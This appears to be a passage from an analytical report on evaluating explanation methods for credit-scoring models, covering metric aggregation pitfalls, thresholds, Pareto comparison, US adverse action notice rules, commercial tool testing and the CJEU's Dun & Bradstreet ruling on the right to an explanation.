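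Feature ablation's lead on the faithfulness estimate is probably exaggerated. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the method and the metric work in similar ways, since both alter features and measure the change in the output. The single-removal values in the four-factor example had the same advantage. The three methods score almost the same on selectivity, a form of the deletion curve. Feature ablation would therefore have either an enormous lead or almost none, depending on which of these two respectable faithfulness metrics the lender chose.

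Entropy needs adjusting before it is averaged across datasets, because its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features. That maximum ranges from 1.39 for the smallest dataset in the study, with four features, to 7.48 for the largest, with 1,776. Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove at least the effect of the differing maximums.

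Some explanation methods optimise a metric while they build the explanation. A program that generates counterfactual explanations, for example, will do well on a metric that rewards small changes. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such a metric may no longer be a reliable test, so a lender should judge these explanations on something the program did not optimise.

### How an irrelevant method can change the winner

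Suppose a lender scores three explanation methods from 0 to 1 on each criterion, with higher scores better. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| K | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A common way to combine such scores is to rescale each criterion so that the worst method in the set gets 0 and the best gets 1, then take an average:

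$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest in the set}}{\text{highest in the set}-\text{lowest in the set}}$$

A's rescaled scores are 1 for faithfulness, (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.4 for stability and 0 for comprehensibility. B's are 0.33, 1 and 0, and K's are 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, A has the highest average at 0.47, followed by B at 0.44 and K at 0.33.

Now the lender adds a fourth method, Z, with scores of 0, 0.50 and 0.40. A matches or beats Z on every criterion, so there is no reason to choose Z over A. But adding Z lowers the minimum faithfulness score from 0.60 to 0, which raises B's rescaled faithfulness from 0.33 to 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 and K's from 0 to 0.67. The averages are now 0.47 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.56 for K, so A has dropped from first to last of the three even though its own scores haven't changed.

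This happens because rescaling alters the weights. Each criterion's range in the set determines how much a given difference in score counts. A's lead of 0.20 over B in faithfulness was two thirds of the original range, but it is only 22% of the new one. B's lead of 0.18 in stability is still 60% of its range. In terms of the original scores, faithfulness carried 36% of the total weight before Z was added and 16% afterwards, although the lender set equal weights both times.

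This could easily happen by accident, because good experiments often include a baseline explanation made of random numbers, which could look much like Z. A vendor who wanted B to win could also do it on purpose, just by adding a bad enough competitor. Adding Z affects the ranking far more than the survey ratings do, since A comes first among the original three with either the auditing weights or the weights for learning what the system can do.

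Using a fixed scale prevents the reversal. If 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible scores, the lender can average the original numbers, which gives 0.640 for A and 0.633 for both B and K, whether or not Z is present. A's lead is now so small that measurement error could easily reverse it, so these scores don't support a clear winner.

A fixed scale is harder to set for metrics with no natural limit, such as how much an explanation changes after small input changes. Dembinsky and colleagues describe proposals to use the scores of random and perfect explanations as the ends of the scale. They also mention the harmonic mean, which is the number of criteria divided by the sum of 1/score, so any very low score sharply reduces the result. The harmonic mean is 0.57 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.61 for K, so the lender would now choose K. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine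 metrics.

### Thresholds and Pareto comparison

A lender can instead set a minimum score on a criterion and reject any method below it. A faithfulness threshold of 0.80 leaves only A. Adding Z doesn't affect whether the other methods pass, because each is judged on its own score. But the result depends on the threshold, since B also passes at 0.70 and all three pass at 0.60.

Thresholds can also show that no method is good enough. If the lender requires comprehensibility of at least 0.50 as well as faithfulness of at least 0.80, all three methods fail. Ranking by average score would still put one method first, even if all of them were bad. With thresholds, the lender would see that it needs to improve a method, and it could start by rewriting A's explanations in plainer language and testing them again.

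A Pareto comparison needs no weights or thresholds. It eliminates a method only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here it eliminates Z and leaves A, B and K.

| Rule | A | B | K | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, rescaled within A, B and K | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 | A |
| Average, rescaled after adding Z | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | B |
| Average on a fixed scale | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.633 | A, barely |
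| Harmonic mean on a fixed scale | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | K |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.80 | Pass | Fail | Fail | A |
| Pareto comparison | Kept | Kept | Kept | None |

The Pareto result is the hardest to dispute but often the least useful, and adding criteria makes it less useful. If ten methods had random, independent scores, on average about three would be Pareto-optimal on two criteria and five on three. On twelve criteria, as in Nauta's full list, all ten would be Pareto-optimal about 98% of the time.

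The choice of metrics also affects a Pareto comparison. In the results from Pereira and colleagues, feature ablation beats Kernel SHAP on the faithfulness estimate, selectivity, average change and entropy, so a comparison on those four metrics eliminates Kernel SHAP. But Kernel SHAP's largest change is smaller, so a comparison that includes that metric keeps it. A lender should decide whether it cares about typical or worst-case instability before it sees which method benefits.

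### Should faithfulness be a threshold?

With a weighted average, a method can score well despite giving false explanations if they are stable and easy to read. Suppose the lender sends every refused applicant the same short letter, which attributes the refusal to a factor the model ignores. Its faithfulness is 0 and its stability is 1. If the lender measures comprehensibility by asking readers to restate the letter, comprehensibility could also be 1. With equal weights, the average would then be 0.67, higher than A, B or K on the same fixed scale.

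Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example, a method that names the same concept for every input. They call fidelity the foundation of the evaluation. Consistency and continuity come next in their rough order of importance, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They add that some uses may call for different priorities.

A threshold excludes unfaithful explanations more directly than a larger weight on faithfulness does. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, a faithfulness weight of 37% is enough to rank the letter below all three methods. But an equally stable and readable letter with a faithfulness score of 0.40 would still beat A unless the weight were about 50%. The lender would have to keep adjusting the weight to exclude explanations it already knew were unacceptable.

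Measuring comprehensibility with a simulation test would also make a single average safer, because the letter's false reason would mislead readers and lower the comprehensibility score too. But the test score would then depend on both faithfulness and comprehensibility, so the lender could no longer tell which one a method lacked.

The strongest argument against a threshold is that faithfulness metrics may not be reliable enough to decide on their own whether an explanation is accepted. With a threshold of 0.80 on the faithfulness correlation, the refused applicant's exact Shapley values would pass or fail depending on how many factors the test removes at a time. A weighted average would reduce the effect of a badly chosen metric, but a metric that measures the wrong property isn't useful even at a third of the weight. The remedy is to choose a metric that checks what the explanation claims.

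Liao and colleagues also object that a layperson using an AI system to help with a decision may accept somewhat less faithfulness in return for a shorter explanation. This is a good reason to leave things out, but not to include anything false. A lender can allow for a shorter explanation by applying the threshold to what it includes and testing separately whether it omits something the reader needs.

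The threshold also needs a justification, because Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear standard for a good score. Doing clearly better than random explanations is a sensible minimum, but a low one. A threshold is easier to justify when the score has a concrete meaning. For example, if faithfulness is the share of refused loan applicants whose stated reason proves true of the model, a threshold of 0.80 accepts false reasons for up to one in five of them. Most people would probably find that far too many, though the same rate might be acceptable for a tool that suggests where a developer should look for bugs.

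When a lender gives applicants reasons for a decision, a faithfulness threshold therefore seems better than a weight. Stability across reruns should also have a threshold, at least where only one answer is right. The lender can then make a Pareto comparison of the methods that pass and decide openly how much of one criterion it would trade for another.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Three items define the question: the model and the output to be explained, the features, and the reference. Four describe the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, how the method samples or combines features, which formal properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a randomisation check, faithfulness and stability metrics, and known weaknesses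 that apply to the case.

For the refused applicant, the checklist would show choices that a list of four numbers leaves out, such as the reference used to calculate utilisation's 2 points and any random sampling that could change the main reason given for her refusal.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit model that has 14 features. They report exact Shapley values, a reference sample of 1,000 records and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, which may distort the Shapley values of both. They also report an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is a squared error and the model's output is a probability of default, so the typical gap between the predicted and actual change in that probability is √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. That would be a serious error for a borrower whose estimated risk is 5%. They report no stability metric, although the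 checklist includes one.

The checklist has no items for comprehensibility, the weights used in a comparison, or the set of methods compared. This is understandable, since it is meant for reporting attributions rather than choosing between methods. But a lender could complete all ten items for A, B and K without mentioning that Z had changed the ranking.

A lender that compares methods should publish the original scores and margins of error for every method it tested, including any it dropped. It should state its weights and thresholds and confirm that it set them before seeing the results. For comprehensibility tests, it should describe the participants and their tasks. Publishing the original scores matters most, because anyone who disagrees with the lender's weights can then apply their own and check whether the same method still ranks first.

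## Evaluating the reasons given for a refused loan

If the refused applicant's lender is in the United States, 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require it to give her its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. The requirement is mainly intended to discourage discrimination, by making creditors explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so they can correct an error or improve their next application.

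### What the notice must contain

Regulation B implements the Act, and Shanklin and colleagues examine its official interpretation in detail. The rules in effect require faithfulness, because the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason.

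The rules require less on comprehensibility. They discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, but a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could write "high utilisation" without telling the applicant what utilisation is or what level would have been low enough.

These rules don't require stable reasons. A lender can use any method to select the reasons, and the official interpretation gives two examples. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The other uses the average of all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

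The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that the duty to give reasons for a refusal applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much other guidance. In April 2026 it removed the *effects test* from the regulation, which had covered practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. The notice duty and the ban on intentional discrimination remain. For explanations, the main loss is the 2022 circular's advice to validate any tool that explains a complex model. That advice was limited because it set no validation method or accuracy threshold, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report from the US research nonprofit FinRegLab.

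### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues proposed a way to choose the reasons, and their bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as several counts of missed payments.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the groups.
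4. Name the groups with the largest shares.

The method was tested on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. A neural network predicted each customer's risk of default, and anyone above 25% was refused. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 86%. Without grouping, the four largest shares went to accounts 30 days late (31%), the amount past due (29%), the age of the credit history (26%) and accounts 60 days late (17%), so three of the four reasons in a notice would have been about missed payments. With grouping, missed payments got 76% and credit age 30%, with small negative shares for balance and utilisation.

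Grouping features also avoids some impossible credit files. Switching features one at a time can produce a file with two accounts 60 days late in the past six months but none 30 days late in the past year.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* explains that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its features' values, so a lender can't just add up the separate values afterwards. In the example from Nair and colleagues, the values of the three missed-payment features add up to 4.55, but their value as a group is 4.48. The value for credit age also rises from 1.57 to 1.79, although credit age was not regrouped. The order of the reasons stays the same here, but reasons with closer values could change places.

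Grouping also loses detail. A lender who sees a large value for a group of credit card features can't tell whether to name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. If the bank has misreported the applicant's card limit, she needs to know which of these counted against her.

### Which approved profile?

Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of each feature as their reference, a profile with a default risk of only 1.6%. Another of their refused applicants had a risk of 29.4%, just over the 25% cutoff. In log-odds, this applicant was 0.22 from the cutoff but 3.24 from the reference. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up therefore lay beyond the point where the lender would have approved the loan.

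Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the regulation's first example uses people who only just passed. Applicants also want to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an ideal customer.

The procedure allows the nearest approved point as a reference, but Nair and colleagues object that the lender only estimates the line between approval and refusal from data, and that a reference that changes with each applicant is hard to explain to many customers. Using the average of the applicants who only just passed would solve the second problem, because everyone would be compared with the same reference.

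The regulation's other example, the average of all applicants, is a weaker choice because a strict lender may refuse people who are better than average. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes such a case in the German credit data, where the applicant's predicted outcome is above the dataset's average. Shapley values computed against that average show how each feature contributed to her above-average prediction, but she wants to know why she fell short of approval.

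### Sharing a joint effect

The law provides much less guidance on joint effects. When the four-factor applicant is compared with the problem-free reference, delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley values, so a notice with two reasons names them. But correcting history or utilisation alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would.

An obvious alternative is to rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues answer with a case where this fails. Suppose a second lender adds the 4 points if an applicant has *either* a short history or high utilisation, and adds no more if she has both:

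$$s=4(h+u-hu)+3d+2.5q$$

The applicant again scores 9.5. Correcting only one of the two problems now leaves the whole penalty in place, so each problem gets 0 points, even though together they account for 4. Her Shapley values are the same as with the first lender, so she can't tell from them which kind of lender she is dealing with.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither rule follows from the law. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but pointing applicants to the most consequential entries better serves the aim of helping them find errors. A lender that uses Shapley values needs to justify putting the avoidance of double counting above that aim.

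They treat the reference and the joint effect as separate questions, but the answer to one can change the answer to the other. The approved applicants closest to the cut-off of 6 score 5.5. One of them has a delinquency and several inquiries but neither of the other problems. The last row of the table uses that profile as the reference. Values are in the order history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries.

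| Rule | First lender (penalty for both problems together) | Second lender (penalty for either problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, problem-free reference | 2, 2, 3, 2.5: names delinquency, inquiries | 2, 2, 3, 2.5: names delinquency, inquiries |
| Effect of correcting one factor | 4, 4, 3, 2.5: names history, utilisation | 0, 0, 3, 2.5: names delinquency, inquiries |
| Shapley, reference scoring 5.5 | 2, 2, 0, 0: names history, utilisation | 2, 2, 0, 0: names history, utilisation |

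With the near-line reference, both lenders give her the same useful notice. Correcting either factor is enough at the first lender, but she needs to correct both at the second.

This depends on where the cut-off is. If the first lender's cut-off were 8, the approved applicants closest to it would score 7 and 6.5, and all of them would have a short history and high utilisation. Compared with them, she differs only in delinquency or inquiries, so the notice would list those two again. Correcting her history or utilisation would still lower her score the most. A reference near the cut-off is therefore a better default than an ideal customer, but it doesn't settle how to treat joint effects.

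The lender could name all four factors here, but couldn't do so for a model with hundreds of features. It could also name the combination, for example "high utilisation with a short credit history". FinRegLab discusses this option for a model in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. An applicant told about the combination might pay down the mortgage first and fall behind on other loans. Evaluators can easily test whether people would misread a notice this way by asking them what they would do next.

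### Testing the tools lenders can buy

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports an evaluation, conducted with FinRegLab, of commercial explanation tools for US lending rules. The researchers believed it was the only independent public evaluation of its kind. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also included open-source tools, such as SHAP and LIME, and kept the companies' individual results anonymous.

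The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers built four models to explain: a logistic regression and a small neural network that used 44 features, and a larger neural network and an XGBoost model that used all 652. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

The study used three criteria. *Fidelity* meant reliably identifying the features that matter to a prediction, which is close to faithfulness. *Consistency* meant that different tools identified the same features, which is agreement between methods rather than stability in any of the senses used above. *Usability* meant giving people information that helps them achieve the regulation's goals, such as improving their chances of approval.

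Without known correct answers, Blattner and Spiess compared each tool with two benchmarks: features chosen at random, and features closely correlated with the ones the tool had named. The second is the harder test, because a tool that finds only the right neighbourhood will not beat it. For refusals, the main results were:

- Some tools passed. Improving the features they named lowered the predicted risk by more than improving the benchmark features did, and applicants with similar credit characteristics were also likely to be refused.
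- Other tools did no better than random choice. Changing the features they named sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction.
- The gap between good and bad tools was wider for the complex models.
- The tools with high fidelity agreed with each other more than the others did. They still disagreed on complex models, but mostly about near-duplicates such as 30-, 60- and 90-day delinquencies, and grouping these removed most of the disagreement.

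No tool was best at every task, and a familiar name was no guarantee, since many SHAP-based tools did well but some did not.

The study did not test finished notices. The bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so they couldn't translate the results into the reasons an applicant would read. A tool that passed gave the lender a sound basis for a notice, but the lender could still lose the meaning when putting the features into words.

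FinRegLab suspected that SHAP-based tools varied because of differences in sampling, and Hwang and colleagues have since found that resampling alone can change the leading reason for the same prediction. A lender should therefore rerun a tool as well as compare it with others. The analysis by Shanklin and colleagues also implies that passing a fidelity test isn't enough to show that a notice gives the *principal* reasons, since both pairs of factors in the table would easily outscore a random feature that the lender's model ignores.

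### The European alternative

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the firm had reached its assessment, she learned that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that EU data protection law entitled her to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a firm must still provide an explanation if its system is complicated. The ruling applies to credit bureaus as well as lenders. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*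 explains that the court had decided in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law gives no such right to an explanation, so it may add little for automated credit scores.

"Actually applied" is a faithfulness requirement, much like "actually scored" in the US rules. The European duty goes further on comprehensibility, because the customer must be able to understand how the firm used her data well enough to contest the result. A US notice that lists only "delinquency" and "inquiries", without more detail, would probably not meet the European duty.

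The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. "Lower utilisation would have got you the loan" fits this suggestion well, although the lender would also have to make clear which other data it used.

A readable explanation can still be false, which worried the Austrian court. Its expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check the explanation. The CJEU instead ruled that if a firm believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This division of work is sensible because the customer gets an account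 she can follow, and the regulator or court can check whether it is true.

### Can a lender pick a convenient explanation?

Refused applicants often want an explanation that gives them grounds to contest the decision, which the lender would prefer they didn't have. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for such disputes. The lender controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, so it can choose a combination that produces a convenient explanation without stating anything false.

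In experiments on the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations to choose from. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

The lender that refused the four-factor applicant has this freedom too. If it knows that its utilisation data contain many errors, it can use the problem-free reference and cite delinquency and inquiries. Both reasons are true, but neither gives her cause to check her card limit.

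One reply is that rules could reduce the lender's discretion. Bordt and colleagues say that no post hoc explanation is uniquely correct, but a reason can still be right or wrong once someone has fixed the question. The CFPB could require lenders to compare applicants with people who only just passed, and to choose their groups and settings before seeing any results. The lender could then no longer pick the problem-free reference to keep utilisation out of the notice. But it would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can lead to different reasons.

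Bordt and colleagues would instead have examiners test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. An examiner who can query the model well enough to check its explanations can do this and ignore the explanations. Direct testing is realistic in lending, where US institutions have for decades run programs to test for discrimination (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026, *The Fair Lending Model*). But the removal of the effects test gives lenders less legal reason under Regulation B to look for unintended disparities. Direct testing also does little for an applicant with an error in her file, because a model can treat every group fairly and still refuse her over a misreported card limit.

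Rudin would have the lender use a readable model. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to misrepresent, but know of no research that tests this when the parties' interests conflict. An outsider could check the reasons, but the lender would still have a choice, since the four-factor formula is readable and still supports two different notices. A readable model may also be less accurate. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the logistic regression ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 82% of the time, against 87% for XGBoost. However, the regression used far fewer features, and neither model had the tuning a real lender would do.

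A lender could also give the applicant some of the examiner's power by letting her change entries in her own file and see whether the decision changes, which is the kind of information the CJEU had in mind. Lenders might object that people would use this to copy the model or game it, but a limit of a few dozen queries per refusal would make copying slow. That many queries would still be enough for her to discover that utilisation alone decided her case, whichever reasons the lender chose to give.
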